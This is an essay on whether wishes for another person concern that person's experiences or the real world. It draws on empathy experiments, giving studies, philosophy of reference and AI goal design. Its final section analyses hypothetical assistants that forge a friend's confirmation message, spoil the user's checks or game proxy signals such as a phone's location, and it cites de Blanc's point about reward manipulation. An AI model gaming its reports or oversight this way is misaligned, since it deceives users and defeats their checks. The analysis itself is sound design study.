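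Yudkowsky thinks a particle still exists when nobody can see it. Physicists accept certain simple laws because these explain a great deal of evidence, and the laws imply that the particle continues to exist. Anyone who thinks it vanishes has to add an extra law. Yudkowsky calls belief in the surviving particle "belief in the implied invisible" and contrasts it with belief in an additional invisible, such as a monster that eats the particle when nobody can see.

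Like Müller's bit model, which favours short programs, this argument treats a theory as simpler when its laws are shorter, however many things they describe. The same equations can describe one galaxy or billions, so extra galaxies or particles do not make the theory less probable.

Suppose people launch a spaceship towards a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time the passengers establish a colony there, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from reaching home. Yudkowsky asks whether sending them would be worth a purely altruistic effort, for the sake of those who will live there happily.

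One reader replied that if he believed nothing existed beyond that horizon, he would expect the same experiences as Yudkowsky, so he saw no point in arguing about it. In a similar exchange about a daughter who leaves on such a ship, another sceptic asked why he should care whether she was alive or dead if he could not experience her either way. He also objected that wanting her to exist is not evidence that she does, just as wanting an afterlife is not evidence of one.

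The sceptic is right that a father's hope is not evidence that his daughter is alive. His reason for believing it comes from what he knows about ships and people. But the sceptic's other point overlooks the decisions the father has to make before she leaves. Suppose the voyage lasts fifty years, the ship will pass out of reach after ten, and he is in charge of loading the food. His own experiences during the last forty years will be the same whether or not he packs enough food for those years, and leaving it out would save a lot of money. If statements about the far side of the horizon are empty, he has no reason to pack the extra food. If he packs it for his daughter's sake, he is acting on a belief about what will happen to her beyond the horizon.

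So a belief can guide what a person does even if it predicts nothing about his later experiences. This is possible because the father can affect his daughter's life at a time when she can no longer affect his. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay compares this to ordinary prudence. A person cannot interact with his future self either, but hunger leads him to bring about a future self who has eaten, and compassion leads him to make another person feel better. The sceptic can answer that the hungry man will be there to enjoy his dinner, but that does not show that he is incapable of wanting one for somebody else.

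The laws of physics imply that the colonists' bodies will go on moving, but to conclude that the colonists will enjoy their lives, we also need the general belief that living people have experiences. James's automaton would be an undetectable exception to that belief. Yudkowsky's argument can therefore extend the belief to colonists beyond the horizon for someone who already accepts that the people next door have experiences, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that their neighbors have experiences.

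In a later essay, *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky considers a proposed rule that a statement can be true or false only if it is about things the speaker can connect to himself through cause and effect. The ship meets this condition because he once saw the shipyard that built it. Yudkowsky leaves readers to work out whether the rule would exclude a kind of consciousness that the brain produces but that has no effects of its own.

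### Helping without expecting news

When people answer questions about imaginary situations, they may make themselves look better than they are. C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, and his colleagues studied what people do when they have a chance to help. Batson uses "empathy" to mean feeling compassionate, warm or tender towards someone in need. He hypothesizes that empathy gives people a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare.

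Researchers cannot see a person's ultimate goal, but they can change the situation and watch what the person does. In an example from Batson and Shaw, Suzie is being unusually attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank and invites John. Frank now knows that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

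In one series of experiments, participants watched a worker who seemed to be reacting badly to electric shocks, and could take the remaining shocks themselves. The researchers told some participants that they would have to keep watching if they declined, and others that they would see no more. Anyone who only wanted to stop feeling upset should have left when leaving was easy. Across more than half a dozen studies with this design, participants who mainly felt anxious or upset helped less when they could easily leave, but those who mainly felt empathy tended to help in either case.

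These results are evidence against the simplest version of the reply about present distress, on which people help in order to stop seeing something unpleasant. They do not rule out every version, because a participant who leaves the room may still be distressed by her memory of the worker.

She might also help to avoid feeling guilty. To test this, Batson's group gave people an excuse not to help. In one study, participants considered giving up some time for a young woman in need, and the pledge form showed that either five or two of the seven people asked before them had agreed. Those who felt little empathy were less likely to help when most others had refused, but those who felt a lot were not. In another study, volunteers could take a person's place only if they first passed a test. When the researchers said that most students failed it, anyone who only wanted a clear conscience could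 volunteer and then not try hard. Participants high in empathy did better on the test when they believed it was difficult.

None of this shows that people would help if they never expected to hear how things turned out. In 1989 the psychologists Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed that empathic people help because they look forward to sharing the other person's joy. If they are right, empathy should make people more helpful only when they expect to hear the outcome. It would also mean that Ana sends the ticket so that she can enjoy Ben's letter.

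Batson and his colleagues tested the proposal in three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In the first, they led participants to feel either low or high empathy for a young woman in need and gave them a chance to help her. Some participants expected to hear later whether she had improved, and others expected not to. In the other two experiments, the researchers told participants that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance that a person in need was better, then let them choose whether to hear an update. Someone who wants to share in good news should be keener to hear the update when it is likely to be good.

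The results of all three experiments were consistent with Batson's hypothesis and did not fit the proposal. This is the laboratory evidence most relevant to Ana, because the first experiment varied whether people expected to find out what happened. It suggests that empathic people do not help merely to hear the news.

They might still help for a pleasure that doesn't depend on hearing what happened. Ana can enjoy picturing Ben in the concert hall as soon as she posts the ticket, and a participant who expected no report could likewise enjoy believing that the young woman would be better off. Withholding the report removes a later experience but doesn't remove that belief. The sceptic who compared people to thermostats could therefore accept all three results.

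Batson and Shaw's definition of a motive also fails to distinguish wanting the young woman to recover from wanting to believe that she has. They define a motive as a force towards a goal that disappears when the goal is reached. But a participant's urge to help would presumably also disappear if someone falsely told her that the woman had recovered. Russell's theory that we want whatever ends our desire has the same problem.

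In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson (2009) judged that 35 years of experiments had given his hypothesis "quite strong support". He is not a neutral judge, and some critics think such experiments could never settle the question. The notes to a book from Atlantic Books (2017) list a reply to him by Wallach and Wallach. Judging by its title, they accept that altruism exists but deny that social psychology experiments can demonstrate it.

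### The child's books and the giver's glow

Even if Ana does not need news, she might care about her own generosity more than about Ben's evening. Economists call the private satisfaction of giving *warm glow*. Batson and Shaw describe an early test of a similar idea. Participants expected to help someone avoid electric shocks. Some then learned that they would not get the chance, and some learned that the shocks had been called off. Those high in empathy felt better if the other person was safe, even when this was due to luck.

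Economists study how donors react when somebody else gives. Suppose the government takes a dollar from a donor and passes it to the charity she supports. If she cares only about what the charity achieves, she will give a dollar less than before, because her dollar and the government's do equal good. Economists call this complete *crowd-out*. If she also enjoys giving, she will cut her gift by less than a dollar.

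A single measurement of crowd-out cannot reveal a donor's motives. In the standard model, a person who cares only about warm glow and always gives away 80 per cent of her money will give 80 cents less when someone takes a dollar from her, only because she has less money. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) therefore measured crowd-out twice, once when the recipient had little and once when they already had a good deal.

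The researchers worked with the American Red Cross and 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each student was paired with a different child, aged between one and twelve, whose home had been badly damaged by fire. A foundation would give a fixed sum to buy the child books, and the student could add any part of her own $40 or $46 and keep the rest. Nobody else was giving the child books. Each student made six decisions with different sums, and the researchers carried out one, chosen at random.

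In the key comparisons, $6 moved from the student to the foundation. A student who cared only about how many books the child received would give $6 less.

| Foundation's gift | Student's money | Average cut in the student's gift per dollar moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from $4 to $10 | Falls from $46 to $40 | $0.97 |
| Rises from $28 to $34 | Falls from $46 to $40 | $0.82 |

When the child would otherwise get very little, the students behaved almost exactly as if only the books mattered. When the foundation was already giving a lot, another book made less difference, and the pleasure of giving seems to have become a larger part of the students' reason to give. The evidence that crowd-out fell between the two cases is fairly weak, because a fall this large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time even if there were no real fall.

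The evidence against pure warm glow is stronger. Sometimes the foundation gave more while the student still had $40. A student who cared only about her own giving would have given the same amount as before. Instead, students gave on average 64 cents less for each extra dollar from the foundation when it was giving little, and about 42 cents less when it was giving a lot.

The researchers also estimated how much weight the students put on each motive. In their model, a student's satisfaction is

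(1 − α − β) ln *x* + α ln *G* + β ln *g*,

where *x* is the money she keeps, *G* is the total spent on the child's books and *g* is her own gift. The weight on the books, α, came out at 0.594 and the weight on warm glow, β, at 0.021. Individuals differed a good deal. Thirty-seven students fitted a model with no warm glow, 33 had both motives, and eight cared only about warm glow. The other seven nearly always gave everything or nothing, so the method could not classify them. In a 2014 version of the paper, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues concluded that altruism largely explains why people give.

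This is good evidence that most of the students cared about more than their own generosity. But the experiment doesn't show whether they cared about the child having the books or only about believing that the child had them. A student who wanted only to picture a child with a bag full of books would also have given less when the foundation gave more. To assure the students that the donations were real, the researchers had one participant in each session watch the whole procedure and go along to post the cheques to the Red Cross. That would reassure a student who cared only about a pleasant thought as much as one who cared about the child.

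To tell these two students apart, an experimenter would have to offer them a choice like the one about the sister, between a better outcome that they will believe is worse and a worse outcome that they will believe is better. The students would have to understand the offer when they chose and forget it afterwards. If most people chose the better outcome, the experience-only theorist could reply only that they did so to avoid distress at the time of choosing. As before, this would not explain why the worse outcome distressed them.

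No experiment of this kind could show whether there is a shared world. Berkeley, a realist and an instrumentalist could all accept the figures from Pittsburgh, because they would all expect the same forms to come back with the same sums written on them. Measuring what motivates people also can't show what would fulfil their wishes. In Batson's shock experiments, the worker's suffering was staged. A participant who offered to take the worker's place may have had an entirely generous motive, but the pain she wanted to stop did not exist. A student in Pittsburgh may have felt the same concern, but there a child who had been through a fire did receive three books, whether or not the student ever thought about it again.

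## What makes a picture of a friend's mind correct, and a picture of this friend

Ana's picture of Ben's evening may be wrong about how he hears the music, or it may fit a stranger just as well. If empathic modelling supplies the object of her preference, it should explain what makes her picture correct and what makes it a picture of Ben. If it only gives her evidence about him, something else has to explain these things.

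### How accurately people imagine one another

For *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments to test whether imagining another person's point of view helps people understand that person. They also asked 336 people online to guess the result, and about 68 per cent expected it to help.

In 15 of the experiments, participants judged strangers. They identified the feeling in a photograph of a face, a posture or a pair of eyes, or watched short videos and decided whether a smile was fake or an answer was a lie. In the other 10, they predicted the opinions and preferences of romantic partners or of people they hardly knew. The researchers told some participants in each experiment to imagine being the other person. Over all 25 experiments, this made them slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread).

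The instruction did make people less self-centred in one task. Participants read about a girl whose sister had moved her violin while she was out. Those who tried to imagine being the girl were less inclined to expect her to look in the new place, which they knew about but she didn't. But a guess can become less self-centred without becoming more accurate. Suppose Ana and Ben would both give a symphony six points out of seven. If Ana reminds herself that Ben is a different person and guesses that he would give it four, she relies less on her own taste but makes a worse guess. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming they agreed about everything.

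The final experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partners answered in words, so the people who asked still had to turn each answer into a number.

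| What the person predicting did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 1.46 |
| Imagined being their partner | 3.95 | 1.71 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 1.21 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 1.15 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 |

Random guessing would produce about three exact matches. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger average error among those who imagined, but it could explain their lower number of exact matches. People who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half.

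Surprisingly, the people who had heard most of the answers before the test did not realize that this had helped them. Those who had asked were not noticeably more confident in their predictions than those who had imagined. On average, participants thought they had matched nearly 14 of their partner's answers when they had matched about six. Ana therefore can't tell how accurate her picture of Ben is from how sure she feels about it.

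These experiments do not show that imagination is useless, because participants without special instructions were also trying to work out what somebody thought, and many of them probably did it by imagining. The couples were also predicting opinions about everyday matters, which may be easier to put into words than feelings at a concert. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people understand other minds, concludes that imagining another person's perspective is likely to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and recommends asking instead.

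### Imagining the friend or imagining oneself

Perhaps the result depends on what people imagine. Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997), in *Perspective-Taking*, played undergraduates what seemed to be a radio interview with a young woman in serious need. They told a third of the students to stay objective, a third to imagine how she felt, and a third to imagine how they themselves would feel in her situation. Both groups that imagined felt empathy for her, but the students who imagined themselves in her place also felt distress of their own. The study measured the students' emotions and could not have measured how accurately they understood her, because the interview was fake.

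*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues, 2020) later combined 177 results from 85 papers that used instructions like these. Compared with people who received no instructions, those told to stay objective felt less concern, but those told to imagine the other person's feelings did not feel significantly more. So researchers who compare imagining only with staying objective may overstate its effect. If people already imagine others' feelings without prompting, that would also help explain why telling them to do so improved accuracy so little.

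Gouveia, Janvier and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, measured how accurately people could guess what someone else had thought and felt. They interviewed parents of children with cancer in Montreal, then had each parent watch the recording and write down what they remembered thinking and feeling at particular moments. Later, 63 cancer-care professionals and nursing students watched a video based on three of the interviews. The video stopped at 18 of these moments, and the viewers guessed what the parent had written.

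Those who imagined how the parents felt scored 56 per cent, and those who imagined themselves in the parents' position scored 53 per cent. The difference could easily be chance, though a study of this size could also easily have missed a small effect of the instructions. Imagining oneself in the parents' position caused more distress. Across both groups, people who focused more on their own feelings tended to guess somewhat less accurately, but this is only a correlation.

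### What an inaccurate picture gets wrong

To find out whether a nurse in Montreal had guessed correctly, the researchers had to compare her guess with what the parent had written. She could not have found out by examining the guess more closely. If Ana's picture of Ben's evening can be wrong in the same way, something other than the picture must make it wrong, and the obvious candidate is Ben's experience.

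Ana's picture of Ben's mind may still help determine what she wants. If a house doesn't match a photograph of it, the photograph is inaccurate, but if it doesn't match the architect's drawing, the builder has made a mistake. Ana can use her memory of the slow movement in both ways. It is her forecast of what Ben will feel, and it may also specify what she hopes he will feel. If the music only amuses him, her forecast was wrong, and she doesn't get all that she wanted.

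An instrumentalist can accept the experiments and describe these errors differently. For him, a picture of Ben is wrong only if it fails to predict what Ben will say or do next. The study of couples fits his view well, because the researchers compared each prediction with the number the partner later marked on a form.

The lie-detection test seems less favourable to the instrumentalist. Participants watched ten people answer questions, such as what their happiest childhood memory was, and half of the answers were false. A participant might correctly predict that a liar would stick to his story and still fail the test by believing it. But the instrumentalist can reply that a good model should predict the researchers' answer key as well as the liar's words. The test of fake smiles is no problem for him either. The people in the videos had learned to move certain muscles, and the correct answer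 depended on which ones they moved, so nobody needed to know whether they were pleased.

No test of this kind could refute the instrumentalist, since researchers can only compare a guess with something they can observe. But undiscovered lies are still a problem for him. If Ben politely praises every concert and always buys a ticket for the next one, Ana could predict everything he does and still be wrong about how he felt. The instrumentalist can call this an error only if he counts Ben's experiences as well as Ana's.

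### Wanting what one cannot imagine

Suppose Ana has another friend, Dev, who has been deaf since birth and is about to have an operation that may let him hear. Ana has heard all her life, so she cannot remember hearing for the first time, and wearing earplugs for a week would be a poor way to find out what it is like. (Eyal and colleagues give a similar example, in which a sighted person puts on a blindfold to learn what lifelong blindness is like.) Ana also has no children, and she wants Ben to become a father because he has longed for it for years.

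The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes her definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes her point of view, for example by revising her core preferences. Becoming a parent may do both.

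Paul's argument concerns people who have to decide whether to have such an experience themselves. Friedman sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A preference between two outcomes is rational only if it is based on information about them.
2. The standard way to get this information is to imagine what each outcome would be like.
3. With an epistemically transformative experience, we cannot imagine this well enough.
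4. We could rely instead on statistics or other people's reports, but then the preference would not be authentically ours.
5. So we cannot make such decisions both rationally and authentically.

Friedman replies that people considering parenthood lack only information about exactly how it will feel to them. They have usually spent time with parents and children, and have had at least somewhat similar experiences. People who have never been mauled by a shark don't know exactly what it is like, but it is still rational for them to prefer to avoid it, and Friedman takes Paul to agree. Friedman also doubts that acting on a deeply held wish is inauthentic just because imagination did not produce it.

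Paul's worry is even less of a problem when someone wants an experience for a friend. If Ben decided to become a father only because fathers said in surveys that they were content, he might seem to have left himself out of the decision. But if Ana wants fatherhood for him because he says he wants it, she is relying on the person who ought to decide.

Ana's two wishes are easy to state without picturing either experience. One comes true if Dev hears, the other if Ben becomes a father. So a preference for a friend does not always come from imagining being him. Someone who thinks it does could reply that Ana imagines something more general, such as Dev being delighted. She may well do so, but other good news could delight him just as much, and she specifically wants him to hear.

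Ana does need some information for her wish to make sense. Friedman imagines two new ice creams called Abracadabra and Zoolander. Someone who knows only the names might prefer one, but nothing about the ice cream itself supports the preference. If Ana wanted Ben to have Abracadabra because of its name, her wish would come true when he ate it, but she would have had no good reason for it. Imagining an experience can give her a good reason, and so can reading about it or asking somebody who has had it.

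An accurate picture of a friend's mind can also leave open what to want for the friend. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a man can take a pill that will end his love for his spouse and friends, his interest in philosophy and his passion for mountain biking. He will then want only to read about science, and will be happier by every measure. If someone offered Ben this pill, Ana could picture his future contentment perfectly and still hope he refused, because he does not want to become that man. According to the essay, the pill would be worse for anyone who prefers not to take it. Many utilitarians would disagree, but picturing Ben's future more accurately would not settle the dispute.

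### Ben and his duplicate

A picture of one person's mind can fit someone else's better. A woman in the study of couples might have made predictions about her husband that matched five of his answers and, by luck, nine of a stranger's. They would still be poor predictions about her husband rather than good ones about the stranger.

In a subtler example, the Montreal researchers had actors study recordings of the interviews and re-enact them to avoid biasing the results, so the nurses saw actors' faces. The actor who wept on screen may have been thinking about her next line, but the researchers compared the nurses' guesses with what the original parent had written, because the performance came from that parent's interview.

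Suppose that on Thursday night somebody makes an exact copy of Ben, with all his apparent memories, and puts the copy to bed in a similar flat in another city. The copy wakes up believing that he is Ben and that he has an old friend called Ana. If Ana's picture of Ben's mind was perfect on Thursday, it now fits both men equally well. On Friday the copy goes to a concert while Ben stays at home with a cold. Ana wanted Ben to hear a concert, so her wish has not come true, even though someone who fits her picture has heard one.

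She might well be pleased for the duplicate if she heard he had gone, but she has been friends with Ben for twenty years, and the duplicate only seems to remember that friendship. One could object that she still ought not to mind which of them went, since the duplicate has every quality she likes in Ben. But even if her attachment to Ben were unreasonable, her wish would still be about him, and we would still need to explain how.

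One explanation, associated with Bertrand Russell, is that Ana's thought is about the one person who fits the description she has in mind. "The shy man who loves Brahms and hates the telephone" fits both Ben and the duplicate, so it picks out neither. "The man who played me a recording of this piece years ago" fits Ben but not the duplicate, who did not exist then.

The better description works because it mentions Ana herself. Strawson pointed out in *Individuals* that a distant part of the universe might repeat ours in every detail. It would contain a woman just like Ana, whose friend had played her the same recording. Any description in purely general terms would fit both friends, so Ana eventually has to use a word like "me" or "here" to pick out her own.

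Another explanation is that Ana's picture is of Ben because he is its cause. In lectures he gave in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that the logician Kurt Gödel had stolen his most famous theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. People who know Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem would then have a description that fits Schmidt. But when they say "Gödel", they are still talking about Gödel, because they learned the name through a chain of people that leads back to him. Ana's chain is much shorter. Her memories and her drawer of letters come from Ben, and nothing in them comes from the duplicate.

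Causes alone don't determine whom Ana's wish is about, either. The postman and Ben's pen also help cause a letter to reach her, so she must at least be thinking of a person, and of the one who wrote it. What she knows can also come from both Ben and the duplicate. If the duplicate had secretly replaced Ben in the first year of their friendship, almost everything Ana knows about "Ben" would come from the duplicate, and her wish would most naturally be about the duplicate. If the replacement happened last month, her wish would still be about Ben. For some date in between, there may be no definite answer.

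### What each kind of reference requires

Neither kind of reference requires the external-world claim. One of Berkeley's minds could fit a description as well as anyone else. A causal connection requires something to carry Ben's influence to Ana, but it need not be physical. In Berkeley's world, God could give Ana the idea of a letter when Ben decides to write one. But if there were many minds and nothing connected them, Ana would have to rely on descriptions, and she could not use the one about the recording, because nobody would ever have played her anything. She would have no way to want something for Ben and not for his duplicate.

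Both kinds require the other-minds claim if her wish is to be about a friend. A solipsist can describe somebody called Ben and trace his idea of Ben back to earlier ideas, but everything that fits the description or belongs to the chain is in the solipsist's own mind. If somebody swapped Ben and the duplicate tonight and Ana never noticed, an instrumentalist who counts only her experiences could not say which man was her friend, because models with and without the swap would predict the same experiences for her.

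Description needs more of the single-facts claim than causal connection does. Saying that exactly one person fits a description says something about everyone, so there must be one answer, valid for every point of view, to who exists. A causal chain starts with Ben and ends with Ana, so only the two of them and whatever connects them must belong to one set of facts, and other people's points of view do not matter.

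List's theory can provide this, because the letters and both bodies belong to the third-personal world that Ana and Ben share. Müller's theory needs an addition, because Ben and the duplicate are in the same self state at the moment of copying. Ana therefore cannot pick out her friend by wishing that someone in that state will hear the concert. She also has to mention the body in her world that wrote the letters.

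Even then, a causal chain may lead only to a body. On Caspar Hare's theory, for example, if Ana followed the letters back to Ben, she would reach only his body.

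## Telling a machine whose values to serve

Ana asks a software assistant to make sure Ben hears the concert on Friday. The assistant's builder has to give it a utility function, and must therefore decide what her request will be about when the assistant acts on it. The function could score the assistant's own inputs, such as the messages it receives, or events in its world model, which contains Ben and the concert hall. Or the builder could leave concerts out of the function and have the assistant copy its preferences from a model of Ben.

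These designs roughly match the view that preferences concern only one's own experiences, the realist view, and the view that preferences for others come from imagining being them. Ana can leave the philosophical question open, but the builder has to choose a design because the program's behavior depends on it.

### A concert and a forged message

Suppose the assistant gets 1 point for success and loses points for the actions it takes. Booking Ben a taxi and reminding him twice loses it 0.2 points and gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go. Without this help the chance is 10 per cent. If Ben goes, he writes to say so nine times out of ten, and he never claims to have gone when he didn't. The assistant can also forge a message from him, which loses it 0.01 points.

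| What the assistant does | Chance that Ben hears the concert | Chance of a message saying he did | Cost | Utility if messages count | Utility if Ben's hearing counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the arrangements | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Forges a message | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Does nothing | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

An assistant that scores its messages will forge one, even if the arrangements are free, because they would still be worth only 0.81, less than the forgery. If the assistant instead scores Ben's evening, it will make the arrangements. It would do nothing rather than forge a message, since a forgery lowers the score by 0.01 and doesn't improve his evening.

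Ana could discourage forgery by ringing Ben on Saturday and telling the assistant to ignore any message she finds was forged. If her call exposes a forgery 40 per cent of the time, forging is worth 0.59, and the assistant will make the arrangements instead. But the assistant could now gain by spoiling the check, for example by persuading Ben to confirm a forged message. There are also outcomes no one can check. The father who loaded food onto his daughter's ship could not have left the loading to a machine that scored messages, because no messages would ever come from the last forty years of the voyage.

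Scoring the world model has its own risks. If the builder uses the location of Ben's phone to represent "Ben hears the concert", the assistant may send the phone to the hall by courier, without Ben.

### When the concepts in a goal go out of date

A goal about things in a world model can also stop making sense when the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this problem an "ontological crisis", where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Its example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense, and it is no longer obvious which states the goal favours.

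Ana's assistant could have the same problem. Its first model might contain an item called Ben that either hears the concert or doesn't. If the assistant later finds that it predicts better with a model of nerve cells and pressure waves, its utility function will refer to something the new model lacks.

Goals about inputs avoid an ontological crisis, because the assistant receives the same messages whichever theory it uses to predict them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, has a goal of this kind: it always tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may find a way to manipulate the signal, as an assistant might forge the messages it is scored on.

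De Blanc proposes that the agent keep its old utility function and apply it to the new model by matching each new state to an old one, or to several old ones with a probability for each. To find a good match, the agent looks for a pair of maps between the models, one in each direction. If it translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would have made directly. Both models should also lead it to expect the same sensations. A computer can add up the mismatches and search for maps that make the total small.

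He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places to stand, and its goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five places. The best translation from ten runs of the search matched each new end with the corresponding old end, and the new second and fourth places with the old second and third. It divided the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end. If its goal had been the old second place, the translated utilities from left to right would have been about 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.

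De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models. The method could also lose a distinction that matters to Ana. Suppose the old model has two versions of Ben's evening. In one he enjoys the music, and in the other, like Lewis's robot, he only behaves as if he does. If both versions respond to every action in the same way and produce the same observations, a translation that swaps them will get the same score as one that doesn't.

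People seem to handle such changes without a formal method. A woman who stops believing in souls still wants her brother to be well. De Blanc suggests finding out how people do this, since anyone building a machine to serve human values may need to know.

### Persons as patterns of matter

An assistant would have less to translate if it could find people and their wishes in whatever physics turned out to be true. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to define how this could work in cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells that change state by a fixed rule. Theories like Harsanyi's start with a list of people and their utility functions, which a cellular automaton doesn't provide.

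Oesterheld takes any pattern on a finite set of cells at a particular time and asks which utility function it has. He treats the pattern as though somebody had chosen it for a purpose, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the purpose:

P(*u*|*s*) = P(*s*|*u*) P(*u*) / P(*s*)

Here *s* is the pattern at that time and *u* is a possible utility function. P(*u*) is higher for functions that are simpler to describe. P(*s*|*u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen this pattern.

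As an example with invented figures, suppose there are only two candidate utility functions, one that favours music, with a prior probability of 0.001, and one that favours nothing, with 0.999. Someone who wanted music might choose the pattern of Ben's body one time in a million, and someone with no aim one time in a trillion. The probability that Ben's pattern favours music is then about 0.999. Both would be equally likely to choose the pattern of a stone, so the probability that the stone's pattern favours music stays at 0.001. A pattern's welfare is the value its possible utility functions assign to the history of the world, weighted by these probabilities. Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every pattern at every time.

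This theory can express Ana's wish quite well. Its utility functions score whole histories, so Ana's pattern on Wednesday can favour histories in which Ben hears the concert on Friday, whether or not she finds out. The theory also distinguishes Ben from a duplicate, because a pattern includes the cells it occupies. Oesterheld had to include the time as well. Without it, identical patterns in the same cells at different times would have the same utility function, and neither could care about its own happiness without caring equally about the other's.

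But these patterns don't match people one to one. Ben's body is one pattern and his body without the left thumb is another, and the formula counts both again at every moment. Ben therefore appears in the sum an enormous number of times, and an assistant meant to serve him in particular would still need someone to specify which terms were his. The theory also doesn't account for experience. A machine as well suited to pursuing music as Ben is would get much the same utility function, even if it had no experience of hearing music. Oesterheld accepts that patterns have no "true intentions" for the formula to identify.

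No computer could calculate the sum, and in the real world it would require complete information about every particle. Oesterheld adds that the formula depends on an unsettled question about what rational agents choose, and that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

### Valuing computations

In a later theory, which Kosoy and Appel presented in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* in late 2021, agents value computations, whatever matter carries them out. The agents form hypotheses about the physical world and the results of computations together. ("Infra-Bayesian" refers to reasoning with sets of probability distributions when one cannot settle on a single one.) An operation called the bridge transform then roughly determines which computations the universe runs, and the agents' values depend on those. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the underlying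 philosophy as the view that whether something exists depends on whether a particular computation takes place anywhere in the universe, in any way.

The theory offers a way to avoid de Blanc's problem. Different hypotheses can describe physical states in completely different terms while the computations stay the same, so a goal about Ben's computations can still apply when the agent changes its theory of physics. Unlike the usual kind of artificial agent, which treats its own actions and observations as fundamental, this agent doesn't treat itself as special. In that respect it resembles someone who has taken up Nagel's impersonal standpoint.

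The original version has an awkward rule, the monotonicity principle. The agent tries to minimise a number called its loss, and under the principle this loss cannot go down merely because the universe runs fewer computations. Roughly, running more computations is always at least as good as running fewer. Suppose only two computations matter on Friday, one in which Ben enjoys the slow movement and one in which he has a migraine.

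| What the universe runs | Losses that fit Ana's wishes | Losses that the principle allows |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Only the enjoyment | 0 | 0 |
| Only the migraine | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 0 |

Ana's column breaks the rule three times. Removing the migraine lowers her loss from 10 to 5 if it is Ben's only experience, and from 6 to 0 if he is also enjoying the music. Removing both experiences lowers it from 6 to 5. An agent that obeys the principle can at best be indifferent to the migraine, as in the right-hand column. It can prefer that Ben have a pleasant evening instead of a painful one, but it cannot want his pain to stop when nothing better will take its place. If Ben needed an operation, the agent could favour an anaesthetic because he would wake up in a better mood, but not because it would spare him the pain.

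This conflicts with a very ordinary wish people have for their friends. Even a defender of the theory has called its conflict with human preferences the strongest objection, and reported that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers new definitions that drop the requirement, which should allow for losses like Ana's.

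It is also difficult to specify which person the agent serves. The theory counts two exact copies of a computation as one. If Ben and his duplicate would hear the same music in exactly the same state of mind, it would make no difference to the agent which of them heard it, or whether both did. For the agent to tell them apart, its goal would have to refer to a larger computation in which they played different parts, such as one that included Ana and the man who wrote her letters.

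### Copying what the friend wants

In 2023, Kaj Sotala suggested a less technical approach in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*. He thinks people care about others by simulating them, predicting what they would want, and valuing the outcomes the simulated person prefers. A friend of his used to collect ball-jointed dolls. The dolls didn't interest him, but he enjoyed the thought of her finding a new one because he simulated her delight.

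Sotala points out that people need such simulations anyway. Two people carrying a table usually know without talking who should take which end, because each can predict what the other would agree to. An artificial system that follows instructions well must also simulate people well, so he thinks ordinary progress in AI will produce most of what kindness requires. Builders would then only have to make the system value what the simulated person wants.

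They would also have to decide whether the system should act on the simulated person's preferences or the real person's. Suppose the assistant's simulated Ben says he would love to go to the concert, but such simulations are right only 60 per cent of the time. Giving Ben what he wants is worth 1, and asking him first subtracts 0.05.

- If the assistant aims to fulfil Ben's own preference, sending the ticket without asking is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.95, so it asks.
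- If it aims to satisfy the simulation it has now, sending the ticket is already worth 1, so it has no reason to ask.

Sotala evidently has in mind the preference of Ben's friend rather than Ben's own. He says that if she lost interest in dolls he would like to know, so that he could fulfil her preferences better. He wants to please her, even though his pleasure comes from the simulation.

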